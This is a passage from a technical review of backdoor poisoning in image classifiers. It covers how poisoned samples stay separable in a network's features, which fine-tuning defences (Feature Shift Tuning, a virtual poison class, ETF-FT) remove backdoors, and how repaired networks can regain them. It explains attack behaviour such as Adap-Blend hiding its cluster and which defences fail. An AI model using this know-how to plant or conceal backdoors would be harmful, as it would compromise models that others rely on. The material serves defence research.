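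Collapse preserves the separation between poisoned and clean samples (the gap between their means divided by the spread within each group) if the network only scales down the trigger signal, but reduces it if other variation replaces that signal. Suppose an earlier layer has a trigger signal t, which averages 0 for clean samples and 1 for poisoned ones, and an unrelated signal x, both with a spread of 0.2 within each group. If a penultimate-layer feature changes from t to 0.01t, the gap and the spread shrink together and the separation stays at 5. If it changes to 0.01t + 0.049x instead, the gap is the same but x supplies most of the spread, so the separation falls to 1.

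### Ten classes under five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether groups that share a label stay separable during neural collapse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane and dog, automobile and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, and deer and truck. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels for about 350 epochs. Training error reached zero, and NC1 and the arrangement of the five class means showed the usual signs of collapse.

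To see what remained inside each label, they computed the average squared distance D between the penultimate features of every two original classes, and within each class. If two classes have the same total variance V over all feature directions, these distances are

D_within = 2V and D_between = 2V + ‖Δ‖²

where Δ is now the gap between the two original classes. The ratio of the second to the first is 1 + ‖Δ‖²/(2V). It doesn't change if all features shrink together, so it measures relative separation. A ratio of 2, for example, means that the gap is 1.4 times √V. If the variance is divided equally among ten directions, the standardised separation is then about 4.5.

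Early in training, distances were small within each original class but not between the two classes of a pair, so the features formed ten groups. The distances between paired classes shrank later, as expected from the labels, but at the end of training they were still larger than the distances within a single class, so the pairs had not fully mixed.

Yang and colleagues then checked whether the original classes could be recovered without their labels. They used t-SNE to reduce the training features to two dimensions, and k-means to split each of the five merged classes in two. They trained a linear classifier on the unreduced features to predict the resulting ten groups. On the CIFAR-10 test set, it identified the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

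They matched the groups to the original classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy, but this can't explain the result, because groups unrelated to the original classes would have given only about 50% accuracy, even with perfect recognition of the merged classes. They did have the advantage of knowing that each merged class contained exactly two groups, which a defender looking for poison would not know.

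The separation also persisted through a run of 1,000 epochs, but the evidence is weaker. It consists of a heatmap of the distances and a t-SNE plot of one merged class, and the recovery test was not repeated. The plot shows two separate clusters that match the original classes, so some difference remained, but t-SNE can make a weak separation look strong. The features may also have had little opportunity to change if the learning rate was already very small for much of the run.

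#### Where the structure was missing

The result depended on how different the merged classes were. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 official groups of five related classes. When Yang and colleagues used these groups as labels, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed but were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were mixed too. Classes separated much better when they were grouped randomly in fives.

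The architecture also mattered. DenseNet-121 gave results similar to the ResNet's, but a VGG network did not separate the original classes within a pair, even at epoch 20. They have no explanation for this. Liu and colleagues' results for BadNets were also less clear on VGG16 than on a ResNet-18. The two results could have a common cause, and both are reasons not to generalise from ResNets.

### A theorem about groups that share a label

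Yang and colleagues proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The inputs come from four Gaussian clusters of equal size, whose means are orthogonal and have the same length τ. Two clusters are labeled +1 and two are labeled −1. Training changes only the hidden layer, and the output is the sum of the hidden units. Each unit cubes small responses, as the filters do in Li and Liu's analysis of backdoors.

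The theorem states that after a certain number of training steps, two samples from the same cluster have much more similar hidden features than two samples from different clusters with the same label.

The proof follows ζ, the response of one unit to the mean of a cluster. For a cluster labelled +1 that makes up a fraction q of the data, the response changes at a rate of about

dζ/dt ≈ ½ · q · τ² · ζ²

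In the theorem, q is always 1/4. A unit's response to a cluster grows faster and faster if it starts above zero, but rises towards zero and stalls there if it starts below. Because the starting weights are random, about a quarter of the units initially respond positively to the first cluster and negatively to the second. These units end up responding strongly to the first cluster and hardly at all to the second, which gives the two clusters different features. Each sample's random noise appears only in that sample, so the units barely learn it, and samples from the same cluster stay close together.

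The labels therefore give the network no reason to separate the two clusters. They separate because different units happen to specialise in each one.

If the same rate applied to a small poisoned group, the group would acquire its own units much more slowly. With 450 poisoned images among 50,000, q is 0.9% instead of 25%, so a response would take about 28 times as long to grow from the same starting value. As in Li and Liu's analysis, this time falls with the cube of the pattern's strength, so a pattern about three times as strong would offset the slowdown. This extension goes beyond the theorem, which assumes equal clusters. It also leaves out the natural content that poisoned images share with images of other classes.

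The theorem is best read as an account of how the groups form. It cannot explain why the separation survives neural collapse, because it covers only a period in which the responses are still small. Its loss function also never levels off as the predictions improve, so there is nothing like a terminal phase. In addition, the theorem requires the number of input dimensions to be much larger than the cube of the number of samples. With 100 samples, that means well over a million dimensions, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

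### How far the analogy with poisoning goes

A poisoned target class also has two kinds of image under one label, and in a dirty-label attack they look very different. A patched cat labeled "airplane" resembles a real airplane about as little as a dog does. This suggests that the two groups could stay separable through collapse, at least in a ResNet.

A poisoned network also has to represent the patch in at least one layer to tell patched cats from unpatched ones. In the merged-label experiment, every dog had the same label, so the network never had to tell one kind of dog from another. But a poisoned network can distinguish patched cats from unpatched ones without keeping patched cats separate from airplanes in its last hidden layer.

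The two halves of each merged class were the same size, which is the easiest case for k-means. They also differed in several ways at once, as airplanes and dogs do in shape, colour, texture and background. If the network stopped representing one of these differences, the others would still separate the classes. Patched images from nine classes, by contrast, may share only the patch. If the network stopped representing the patch in its penultimate features, these images would no longer form a single group, although smaller groups based on their original classes might remain. Tajalli and colleagues saw such subgroups under WaNet.

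Clean-label attacks more closely resemble the case of bicycles and motorcycles. A patched airplane is still an airplane, so the CIFAR-100 results suggest it could mix with the other airplanes. This fits the merger Liu and colleagues saw under the label-consistent attack. But that attack also perturbs the airplane so that it looks less typical to the network, which may be why other studies found a separate cluster.

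A more direct test would start by merging only 450 dog images with 5,000 airplane images, which would show the effect of group size. Replacing the dog images with patched images from nine classes would then show the effect of relying on a small shared pattern.

### Collapse under label noise

Dirty-label poisoning is also a form of label noise, since the poisoned samples carry false labels. Ordinary label noise has no trigger, so it shows what happens when a network has to fit false labels without a shared feature that predicts them.

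In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from four image datasets. They replaced between 2.5% and 40% of the labels with random ones, about half of which would still be correct because there were only two classes. Training lasted 200 epochs, long enough for neural collapse to appear.

They compared memorisation with dilation. Memorisation is the total distance between the features of the samples with replaced labels and the average test features of their true classes. It is high when the network has moved mislabelled samples far from their true classes. Dilation is NC1 measured on test images, and it is high when the features of unseen images from the same class are widely scattered.

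With the usual cross-entropy loss, the square root of the dilation grew roughly in proportion to the memorisation, as long as memorisation was not too large. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to mislabelled images looking no different from correctly labelled ones. To fit a cat labelled "airplane", the network has to map it away from similar-looking cats. This makes the network map cats in general less consistently, so the features of unseen cats spread out.

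Their mathematical model turns this relationship into a limit on how far mislabelled samples can move. Let D be the distance between the means of two classes, η the noise level and C a constant that describes the network. Moving the mislabelled samples all the way to the mean of their new class requires the clean samples to have a spread of at least

r = ηD²/C

Fitting the false labels better then means fitting the correct ones worse. The best balance may therefore leave the mislabelled samples short of their new class mean, on the side nearer their true class.

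A trigger should weaken this limit, because it gives the network a reliable way to tell a poisoned cat from a clean one. The network can then move all the patched cats together without disturbing the others, which is equivalent to a larger C. If this is right, poisoned samples should end up nearer the target-class mean than randomly mislabelled samples do. There is no reason in the model for them to stay apart once the limit no longer restricts them. But the model covers only two classes and lets the network place the mislabelled samples freely within the limit, so it leaves out the persistence seen in the merged-label experiment.

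Accuracy on clean test images also suggests that networks accommodate triggers more easily than label noise. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced 10% of the labels in the full CIFAR-10 training set, which would have made about 9% of all labels wrong, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 78.5% to 70.9%. The backdoored traffic-sign network in *BadNets* lost less than one percentage point. The tasks differ, so only the direction of the comparison is informative.

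The training loss can change how far mislabelled samples move. Networks trained with label smoothing, which sets the target slightly below full confidence, memorised less and were usually more accurate on test images. Two studies of poisoned data could therefore find different gaps between poisoned and clean samples just because one used label smoothing.

Yang and colleagues found a related result when they split classes instead of merging them. They randomly divided each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, so nothing in an image showed which of the two labels it had. The features first formed ten groups and later moved towards twenty, but at the end of training the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to other classes. As with the merged labels, the features reflected both the images' appearance and their labels.

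### Training data and unseen inputs

These findings concern training samples, except for the accuracy and dilation measured on test images. An attacker, however, cares about triggered test inputs, and researchers disagree about whether neural collapse extends to unseen data.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that collapse on the training set does not carry over to test data. They define two kinds of test collapse. In the weak kind, the features of every test input converge to one of k points, where k is the number of classes. In the strong kind, they converge to the point for the correct class. Both definitions require this convergence for a training set of any fixed size as training continues indefinitely.

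Strong collapse is practically impossible by this definition, because a network trained on only ten images would have to classify every new image correctly. Weak collapse is possible in principle, but Hui and colleagues did not find it. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The variance within classes usually became very small on the training set, although it stayed noticeable in a few cases. It never became negligible on the test set.

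Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion. For two classes with feature variances V₁ and V₂ and means μ₁ and μ₂, they measured

(V₁ + V₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

This measure fell during training on both training and test images, across several datasets and two types of network. If the training set is large enough, the measure provably cannot be much higher on unseen samples than on the training samples. The proof's allowance for error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples in each class.

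Much of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. Galanti and colleagues showed that the variance on test data falls, and gave a bound that tightens with more data. Hui and colleagues call it collapse only if the variance vanishes with a fixed amount of data. The evidence from both studies is compatible with partial contraction, where the variance on test data falls a long way but levels off well above zero.

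The merged-label experiment supports this reading. Yang and colleagues found that a classifier using the network's features reached 93% accuracy on the ten original classes. If every test image had collapsed to one of five points, the classifier could not have told the two classes in a pair apart, and its accuracy could not have exceeded 50%.

Hui and colleagues also found signs that collapse can damage this finer structure. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish only animals from objects, using eight CIFAR-10 classes, and saved it at several points during training. They then trained each saved network further on the eight original classes. The networks that had collapsed more ended up less accurate. Unlike in the merged-label experiment, a linear classifier on the unchanged features did much worse than retraining the whole network, possibly because each label covered four classes with more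 in common than an airplane and a dog. The structure inside a collapsed class may weaken gradually even if it never disappears.

#### Consequences for triggered test inputs

In a dirty-label attack, triggered test inputs should land close to the poisoned training samples if test features contract almost as much as training features, because both are images from other classes with the same trigger. If the poisoned cluster stayed separate during training, its position would then be a good predictor of where triggered inputs fall later. If the poisoned samples had merged with the clean ones, the triggered inputs would probably be hard to detect from these features too.

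The guarantee is weaker for a small poisoned group. If the allowance for error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the group's size, it is about 3.3 times as large for 450 poisoned images as for 5,000 clean ones, and about 14 times as large for 25 poisoned images. The guarantee also assumes the unseen inputs come from the same distribution as the training samples. That assumption fails for Adap-Blend, whose trigger is stronger at test time, and for clean-label attacks.

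If test features contract much less than training features, the separation between poisoned and clean training samples is a poor guide to their separation at test time. Suppose the poisoned and clean samples are 0.01 apart in both sets, but the spread is 0.002 in training and 0.1 at test time. The gap divided by the spread is then 5 on the training set and 0.1 on test inputs. Poisoned training samples can also merge completely with the clean ones while triggered test inputs remain far from the target-class mean, because the network was never trained on those inputs.

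Earlier layers may keep poisoned and clean samples apart for longer. In a preliminary experiment with a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images, Hui and colleagues found that the training features contracted first and most in the last hidden layer, and least in the first layer. If deeper networks and poisoned data follow the same pattern, poisoned samples that have merged with clean ones in the penultimate layer could still form a visible cluster a few layers earlier.

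## What does fine-tuning do to the separation?

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further, usually on a small set of clean images. It can disable a backdoor by changing the features of triggered inputs, or by moving the boundary of the target class without changing the features. When only about 1% of the training data is poisoned, ordinary fine-tuning on clean images often does neither. Methods that reset the final layer, or that train it on poisoned samples with a new label, work much better. Their results suggest that triggered inputs and clean target-class inputs can be linearly separable even when they look mixed in a plot of their features. This evidence is indirect because it consists of attack success rates and t-SNE plots, not measurements of the gap between the two groups before and after fine-tuning.

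### Separate features inside and outside the target region

The final layer divides the feature space into regions, one for each class. A feature vector h lies in the region of the target class t if, for every other class j,

(w_t − w_j) · h + b_t − b_j > 0

Triggered inputs can form a distinct cluster inside the region that the network classifies as the target class, so the backdoor works. After a successful repair, they may still lie apart from the clean target-class inputs, but outside that region. A plot of the points without the decision boundaries can look the same in both cases.

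Suppose that three feature coordinates represent airplane content, cat content and the trigger. A clean airplane is at (1, 0, 0), a clean cat at (0, 1, 0) and a patched cat at (0, 1, 1). The airplane score exceeds the cat score by

2 × airplane content − 2 × cat content + 4 × trigger

This lead is +2 for the clean airplane, −2 for the clean cat and +2 for the patched cat. The network therefore classifies the patched cat as an airplane, even though the patched cat's features are closer to those of the clean cat (a distance of 1) than to those of the airplane (1.73).

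Lowering the trigger's weight from 4 to 0 would remove the backdoor without moving any of the points. Fine-tuning could also remove it by erasing the trigger coordinate, which would move the patched cat closer to the airplane, to the same place as the clean cat, 1.41 away. To interpret a change in distance, a researcher therefore also needs to record the target class's lead.

A backdoored version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, is an example of the first situation. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with the text features of each class name, so the text features act as the final layer's weights. *Neural Antidote* (2025) reports that, on a t-SNE plot, triggered images fell within the target class's boundary but clearly apart from genuine images of that class. Its defence tunes the text prompts to draw a boundary between the two groups.

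### Retraining on clean images

The most detailed comparison of fine-tuning methods is Min, Qin and colleagues' *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023). They trained ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 held-out clean images, equal to 2% of the original training set.

At poisoning rates of 10% and 20%, retraining only the final layer brought the attack success rate below 5% under BadNets, Blend and SSBA (which hides a different faint trigger in each image). Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning the whole network also worked at these rates, but less well. For the label-consistent attack (LC), both methods already worked at a poisoning rate of 5%.

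At lower poisoning rates, both methods failed against most attacks. The table shows their results at a rate of 1%, along with those of two variants that start from a new, random final layer.

| What Min and colleagues tuned | BadNets ASR | Blend ASR | SSBA ASR | LC ASR | Clean accuracy (BadNets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 98.12% | 79.54% | 99.16% | 94.52% |
| Final layer only | 100% | 98.98% | 82.39% | 99.98% | 94.02% |
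| Whole network | 99.83% | 82.36% | 30.16% | 94.83% | 92.12% |
| Whole network, after resetting the final layer | 16.72% | 61.23% | 21.04% | 89.86% | 93.37% |
| Feature extractor only, with the final layer reset and frozen | 3.18% | 8.50% | 5.58% | 64.97% | 91.56% |

Min and colleagues attribute the difference between high and low poisoning rates to the features. They plotted the features of half the CIFAR-10 test set under the Blend attack. At 10% poisoning, the triggered images lay clearly apart from the clean target-class images. At 1%, the two groups looked tangled, both before and after tuning the whole network. The groups separated when they reset and froze the final layer and tuned only the feature extractor.

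In the plots, the triggered images lay apart from the target class both in the original network at 10% poisoning, where the backdoor worked, and in the repaired network at 1% poisoning, where the attack success rate was 8.5%.

However, groups that overlap in a t-SNE plot may still be separable in the original features. For example, the SPECTRE detector found nearly all of Qi and colleagues' Blend-poisoned training samples at a poisoning rate of only 0.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because Min and colleagues plotted triggered test inputs and used a larger network. But it suggests that poisoning 1% of the data with Blend can leave a separation that t-SNE doesn't show.

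#### Why clean images may not be enough

Even if the triggered inputs form a perfectly distinct cluster, retraining the final layer on clean images can leave the backdoor intact. With cross-entropy loss, an update on a batch of images changes the weight vector of class c by

η × average of (y_c − p_c) h

where η is the learning rate, p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c, and y_c is 1 if the image belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. The change is a weighted sum of the features of clean images. If those features have no component in the direction of the trigger, the update can't alter the final layer's response to it.

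In the three-coordinate example, without weight decay, the trigger's weight of 4 would stay the same however long the retraining lasted. With a typical weight decay of 0.0005, a learning rate of 0.5 and no momentum, the weight would halve in about 2,800 updates, or about 350 epochs on 1,000 images in batches of 128.

Clean retraining can still succeed if it makes the natural features outweigh the trigger. Let c be the size of the negative weight on cat content, with c starting at 2. The patched cat's lead for "airplane" is 4 − c, so the network classifies it as a cat once c exceeds 4. But if the network has kept only a tenth of the cat content in the patched image, the lead is 4 − 0.1c, and c has to exceed 40.

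So separability alone can't explain why the method worked at 10% poisoning. It means a suitable boundary exists, but clean images contain no information about which side the triggered inputs should be on. The triggered images may have kept more of their original content at the higher rate. This would fit the information that Liu and colleagues measured in WaNet's poisoned samples, but not their Blend results, where the samples kept almost no original content even at 10%. Measuring the final layer's response to the trigger and to natural content before and after retraining would help settle the question.

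Tuning the whole network has a similar limitation. A filter that responds only to the BadNets patch may be inactive on clean images, and those images would then produce no gradient to change it. Blend and SSBA spread their triggers over the whole image and probably rely more on filters that clean images also activate. This may be why tuning the whole network weakened those two backdoors but barely affected BadNets.

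### Resetting the final layer and Feature Shift Tuning

If the final layer is reset to random weights and frozen, the feature extractor has to move the clean images of each class to fit the new weights. The training objective doesn't require triggered images to follow the target class to its new position. Under BadNets at 1% poisoning, the attack success rate was 3.18% with this method and 99.83% without it.

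The method isn't reliable, though. It left 65% of LC attacks successful at 1% poisoning, and on the GTSRB traffic signs it left 82% to 96% of Blend attacks successful at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%. Triggered images may follow the target class if the two already have similar features in earlier layers, because later layers would then move both groups together.

Freezing a random final layer also costs accuracy. Min and colleagues therefore designed Feature Shift Tuning (FST), which resets the final layer but trains it together with the feature extractor. If w is the new set of final-layer weights and w_old the original set, FST minimises

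classification loss on clean images + α⟨w, w_old⟩

while keeping the length of w equal to that of w_old. The inner product ⟨w, w_old⟩ multiplies each new weight by the corresponding old one and adds up the results. It is positive when the two sets of weights point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposite directions. Minimising it pushes the new weights away from the old ones. The constant α, which is 0.2 on CIFAR-10, sets the strength of the push. Without the limit on length, the network could keep lowering the penalty by making w longer.

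Min and colleagues meant the change in weights to force a change in features. A defender has no triggered images and so cannot directly push triggered and clean features apart. Min and colleagues therefore used the old weights as a proxy for the features.

The penalty probably also acts on the trigger more directly. Each update subtracts a multiple of w_old from the new weights. The loss on clean images counteracts this for airplane and cat content, which the network still has to recognise, but does little or nothing to counteract it in the trigger's direction. A weight that was +4 in the original network can therefore become negative, so that the trigger counts against the target class.

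FST's attack success rates support this explanation. Under BadNets at 1% poisoning, the rate was 0.01%, or about one image in 9,000. The repaired network had a clean accuracy of 92.81%. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would misclassify about 0.8% of clean non-target images as the target class, or about 70 in 9,000. A network that ignored the trigger would assign triggered images to the target class at the same rate, but this network seems to have done so far less often.

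This reversal could happen in the final layer even if the features stayed the same, so the low attack success rate alone is not enough evidence that FST works by shifting features, although the plots do show triggered images moving away from the target class. Applying the penalty with the feature extractor frozen would distinguish the two effects.

FST worked across the tested attacks. Over 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 0.52%, with a clean accuracy of 93.07%. Tuning took ten epochs, or about 80 weight updates. Even with only 50 clean images, the overall attack success rate stayed below 2%. Clean accuracy fell more for a larger pretrained network, a Swin Transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, dropping from 85.2% to 79.7%.

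Qi and colleagues designed the Adap-Blend attack to suppress the cluster. Before tuning, triggered and clean target-class features looked tightly tangled, and the attack success rate was 83%. After FST, the groups were clearly apart and the rate was 1.4%. The clean tuning images contained no trigger, so they couldn't have taught the network to recognise it. The information that distinguished the groups must already have been in the network, either in earlier layers or in a part of the features that the pre-tuning plot didn't show. This information need not have represented the trigger, because the triggered images may have returned to their original classes.

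VGG19, whose classifier has more than one linear layer, was an exception. FST failed to remove the backdoor when Min and colleagues applied it only to the last linear layer, but worked when they applied it to the whole classifier. The trigger may no longer have had its own direction by the last layer, so pushing that layer's weights away from their old values could not target it.

### A new class for the poisoned samples

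The second stage of CSC leaves the features unchanged. After 100 epochs of ordinary training, Shi and colleagues freeze the feature extractor and relabel the samples flagged in the first ten epochs as a new virtual class, which is class 11 if there are ten real classes. They then retrain the final layer for ten epochs on the whole training set, including the relabelled samples.

Retraining on the relabelled samples updates the network with feature vectors that have a trigger component, which clean images lack. In the three-coordinate example, the patched cat at (0, 1, 1) now has the label "class 11", so the final layer can learn a large positive weight on the trigger for class 11 and a lower weight for airplane.

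On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate over ten attacks fell from 96.55% to 0.02%. Clean accuracy was 94.37%, compared with 94.66% for networks without the defence. Both accuracy figures include a run without an attack. The defence trains the network to classify a patched cat as "class 11", so a low attack success rate does not mean that the network classifies it as a cat. A user could treat a "class 11" output as a warning.

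Shi and colleagues also compared ways of removing the backdoor using the same flagged samples. Unlearning, which trains the network to get the poisoned samples wrong, removed the backdoor but lowered average clean accuracy across four attacks to 74.7%. Under the clean-label attack SIG, clean accuracy was 49.6%. The virtual class kept average clean accuracy at 95.0%, and its attack success rate was almost as low as unlearning's. Separating the groups in the final layer was enough, without changing the features and risking damage to those that clean images use.

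#### What the frozen features imply

CSC was similarly successful at a poisoning rate of 1%. Over four dirty-label attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 98.53% to 0.013%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.38% to 94.78%. One of the four was Blend with the Hello Kitty trigger, which Min and colleagues also used. Both groups trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs.

| Blend with Hello Kitty, 1% poisoning | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy after |
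|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues: final layer retrained on clean images | 98.12% | 98.98% | 94.51% |
| Shi and colleagues: final layer retrained with a virtual class | 99.35% | 0.01% | 94.65% |

If both results hold, the features that looked tangled in Min and colleagues' plot were probably still linearly separable. A final layer can only draw flat boundaries, and CSC's final layer placed almost every triggered test image outside the target region while clean accuracy hardly changed. CSC also retrained on far more images, but more clean images would not have helped if the features contained no trace of the trigger. The main caveat is that the two results come from different networks, whose training settings may have differed in other ways.

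We can also use these results to roughly estimate the separation. Over the ten attacks on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 0.39 percentage points, or 39 of the 10,000 test images. If all 39 belonged to the target class, which has 1,000 test images, about 4% of that class was on the wrong side of a boundary. For two bell-shaped groups with equal spread, error rates of 0.02% and 4% correspond to a separation of about 5.3 standard deviations.

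This figure measures the separation along the direction that best divides the groups, which may differ from the direction between their means. It is uncertain because Shi and colleagues' accuracies vary between experiments. For SIG, CSC's clean accuracy is 93.67% in their main comparison and 95.74% in their comparison of removal methods. But the estimate isn't very sensitive to such differences. If the boundary had put 20% of the target class's images on the wrong side, the separation would still be about 4.4.

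CSC also seems to tolerate missed samples. Its first stage found only 85% of the Adap-Blend samples, so the other 15% kept the target label during retraining, but the attack success rate was still 0%. If the missed samples had much the same features as the found ones, the relabelled samples would have outnumbered them by more than five to one in that part of the feature space, and the final layer would have favoured the virtual class there.

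Shi and colleagues posted CSC as a preprint in April 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. Zhao and Wressnegger found two clusters, which supports the premise that poisoned samples separate early, but they did not test the virtual class. *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* uses a similar idea, splitting the data into clean and poisoned subsets and then training a network to assign the poisoned subset to a "trap class". This supports using an extra class, but because the network is trained with that class, rather than having only its final layer changed, the paper doesn't test whether the features of an ordinary backdoored network are linearly separable.

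A direct test would be to freeze the features of the networks that Min and colleagues poisoned at a rate of 1%, then fit a linear boundary between the samples known to be poisoned and those known to be clean. If the boundary also worked on triggered test inputs, that would show that the tangled appearance came from t-SNE and that clean retraining failed for lack of information.

### Estimating the trigger's effect from clean images

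A defender who has no poisoned samples can try to construct a substitute. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate how the trigger shifts an image's penultimate features. This shift, from a clean cat to the same cat with a patch, differs from the gap Δ, which is the difference between the clean airplanes and the poisoned samples labelled "airplane".

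For each class k, the method finds the shortest vector s that would move every clean image into the region of that class. Ignoring the biases, as Iwahana and colleagues do, the condition for every clean feature vector h and every other class j is

(w_k − w_j) · (h + s) ≥ 0

For each j, only the clean image that is hardest to move matters, so ten classes give just nine constraints, and a standard optimiser can find the solution. The vector s should be unusually short for the attacker's target class, because backdoor training moves that class's boundary closer to the clean images of other classes. The method then fine-tunes the network to classify clean images correctly even with this s added to their features.

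In the three-coordinate example, the clean cat's lead for "airplane" is −2. The shortest shift that takes the cat to the boundary is (0.17, −0.17, 0.33). This estimate points in a similar direction to the trigger's true shift, (0, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.82, but it is shorter (0.41 compared with 1) and includes some natural content.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Iwahana and colleagues found a strong correlation between the estimated and true shifts across individual features. Their argument that a barely visible trigger must shift the features only slightly is less convincing, because a network can greatly amplify a small change in an image. Granziol found that adding the trigger cut the images' average distance to the target-class mean to about a quarter of its original value, so the images must have moved well past the halfway point, where a boundary might lie.

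The method also can't recover the whole separation, because its solution s always lies within the few directions that affect the network's output. It leaves out any part of the trigger's shift perpendicular to them. Fine-tuning could make a network resist s while triggered images still differed from clean ones in those perpendicular directions.

### Longer poisoned training and ETF-FT

If the cluster became entrenched during the terminal phase, longer training might make the backdoor harder to remove by fine-tuning. One experiment by Gu and colleagues seems to show this. Their method, ETF-FT, replaces the final layer's weights with a random simplex ETF, freezes them and tunes the rest of the network on clean images. Min and colleagues' method also freezes a random final layer, but in ETF-FT the new weight vectors have equal lengths and equal angles between them.

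Gu and colleagues applied ETF-FT to two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% BadNets poisoning, one for 350 epochs and the other until training error reached zero, at about epoch 120. The ± values are standard deviations over ten repetitions.

| Poisoned training | Clean accuracy before | ASR before | ASR after tuning with 5% clean data | ASR after tuning with 1% clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
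| 120 epochs | 90.66% | 94.78% | 0.86 ± 0.23% | 0.72 ± 0.23% |
| 350 epochs | 88.95% | 95.06% | 2.85 ± 0.68% | 4.22 ± 2.05% |

The backdoor was easy to remove in both cases. After fine-tuning with 5% clean data, the 120-epoch network had a clean accuracy of 91.3%. If its errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 1% of non-target images would be misclassified as the target class even without the trigger. Its attack success rate was 0.86%, about what we would expect if the trigger had no effect. By the same calculation, the trigger added only about two percentage points to the attack success rate of the 350-epoch network.

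The difference between the networks is larger than the variation between repetitions, but that variation seems to come only from the fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues give a single starting accuracy and attack success rate for each training length, which suggests that they trained one network per length and fine-tuned it ten times. Two networks trained for the same number of epochs might differ as much as these do.

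The networks may also differ in ways unrelated to the cluster. Longer training can change the size of the weights, so the same fine-tuning learning rate can change the network by a different relative amount. The longer-trained network was already less accurate on clean images before fine-tuning.

Gu and colleagues did not measure the gap or the standardised separation in either network, and a higher attack success rate after tuning could mean that the triggered and clean groups were further apart or closer together. A more distinct cluster might make the backdoor harder to remove because the network represents the trigger more strongly. But Min and colleagues' explanation implies that a backdoor is harder to remove when triggered and clean features are tangled. If so, the 350-epoch result would suggest that the groups had moved closer together.

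Another of Gu and colleagues' experiments helps explain why ETF-FT works. They designed the method to restore the symmetry that they believe backdoors disturb, then applied it to a network they had poisoned while holding its final layer fixed as a perfect simplex ETF. With 5% clean data, the attack success rate fell from 90.65% to 2.56%. The original final layer was already symmetric, so restoring symmetry can't explain the repair. The repair more likely worked because the new ETF pointed in different directions. In a space with 512 features, as in this type of ResNet, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04.

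This agrees with Min and colleagues' finding that replacing the final layer helps when ordinary tuning fails. Gu and colleagues also tested a vision transformer poisoned at 10% with an optimised trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning with 5% clean data left the attack success rate at 100%, while ETF-FT reduced it to 10.8%. A high poisoning rate therefore doesn't always make a backdoor easy to remove, and the rule Min and colleagues observed in convolutional networks may not extend to transformers.

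To test whether longer training makes the cluster harder to remove with fine-tuning, a researcher would need to train several poisoned networks and save each one at several epochs before and after it reaches zero training error. They would then measure the gap and spread in every saved network before fine-tuning it at several learning rates. Poisoning 1% of the data, rather than the 10% that Gu and colleagues used, would make the test more sensitive, because at 10% even simple methods remove most BadNets backdoors from a ResNet.

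## Does the separation survive after the backdoor seems to be gone?

The separation can survive. An attack success rate (ASR) near zero means that the trigger rarely produces the attacker's chosen output, but it may still change the network's features. Repaired image classifiers regain a backdoor much more easily than clean networks acquire one, which suggests that some trace of the trigger remains. Most of the evidence consists of ASRs, so it is unclear what that trace is. No published study seems to have tracked the gap and the spread through a repair and the training after it.

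### What a low attack success rate leaves open

In the three-coordinate example, suppose that further training gradually weakens the patched cat's trigger coordinate from 1 to s. The lead of "airplane" over "cat" is then 4s − 2, so the network outputs "airplane" as long as s is above 0.5. The attack still works at 0.51 but fails at 0.49, even though the patch still moves the features almost half as far as it did originally. The ASR can therefore stay the same while the features change a lot, then drop abruptly after a tiny further change. With many images, the ASR falls more smoothly because each image has its own threshold.

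The gap between triggered images and clean airplanes also becomes harder to interpret after a repair. If the network classifies a patched cat correctly, its features should be far from those of airplanes whether or not the network still represents the patch. Comparing the features of the same cat with and without the patch is more informative. This comparison needs a baseline from a network that never saw poisoned data, because even that network will show some difference when the patch covers part of the picture.

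### Repaired networks that regain the backdoor

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) later tested how lasting such repairs are in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They repaired backdoored image classifiers with five existing methods, including their own Feature Shift Tuning, and then exposed the networks to the trigger again in a short round of further training. All five methods had reduced the ASR to a very low level, but it quickly rose again, to about 85% on average for Feature Shift Tuning and about 82% for a pruning method.

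Clean networks kept a low ASR under the same treatment, so the repaired networks must have retained something that made the trigger easier to learn. Networks repaired by "exact purification", in which the defender knows the trigger and trains on triggered images with their correct labels, also kept a low ASR. This method is rarely possible in practice, but it shows that a lasting repair exists.

The example suggests that the other networks may have kept the trigger feature. If a repair only lowers the trigger's weight in the final layer, changing that one weight would bring the backdoor back, whereas a network whose trigger coordinate has been erased must first rebuild the feature. However, Min and colleagues inferred the leftover features from the speed of relearning and did not measure them. The networks could also have relearned quickly because their weights in many layers were still close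 to those of the backdoored network.

They examined this second possibility by mixing the weights of the backdoored and the repaired network:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W_backdoored + t · W_repaired

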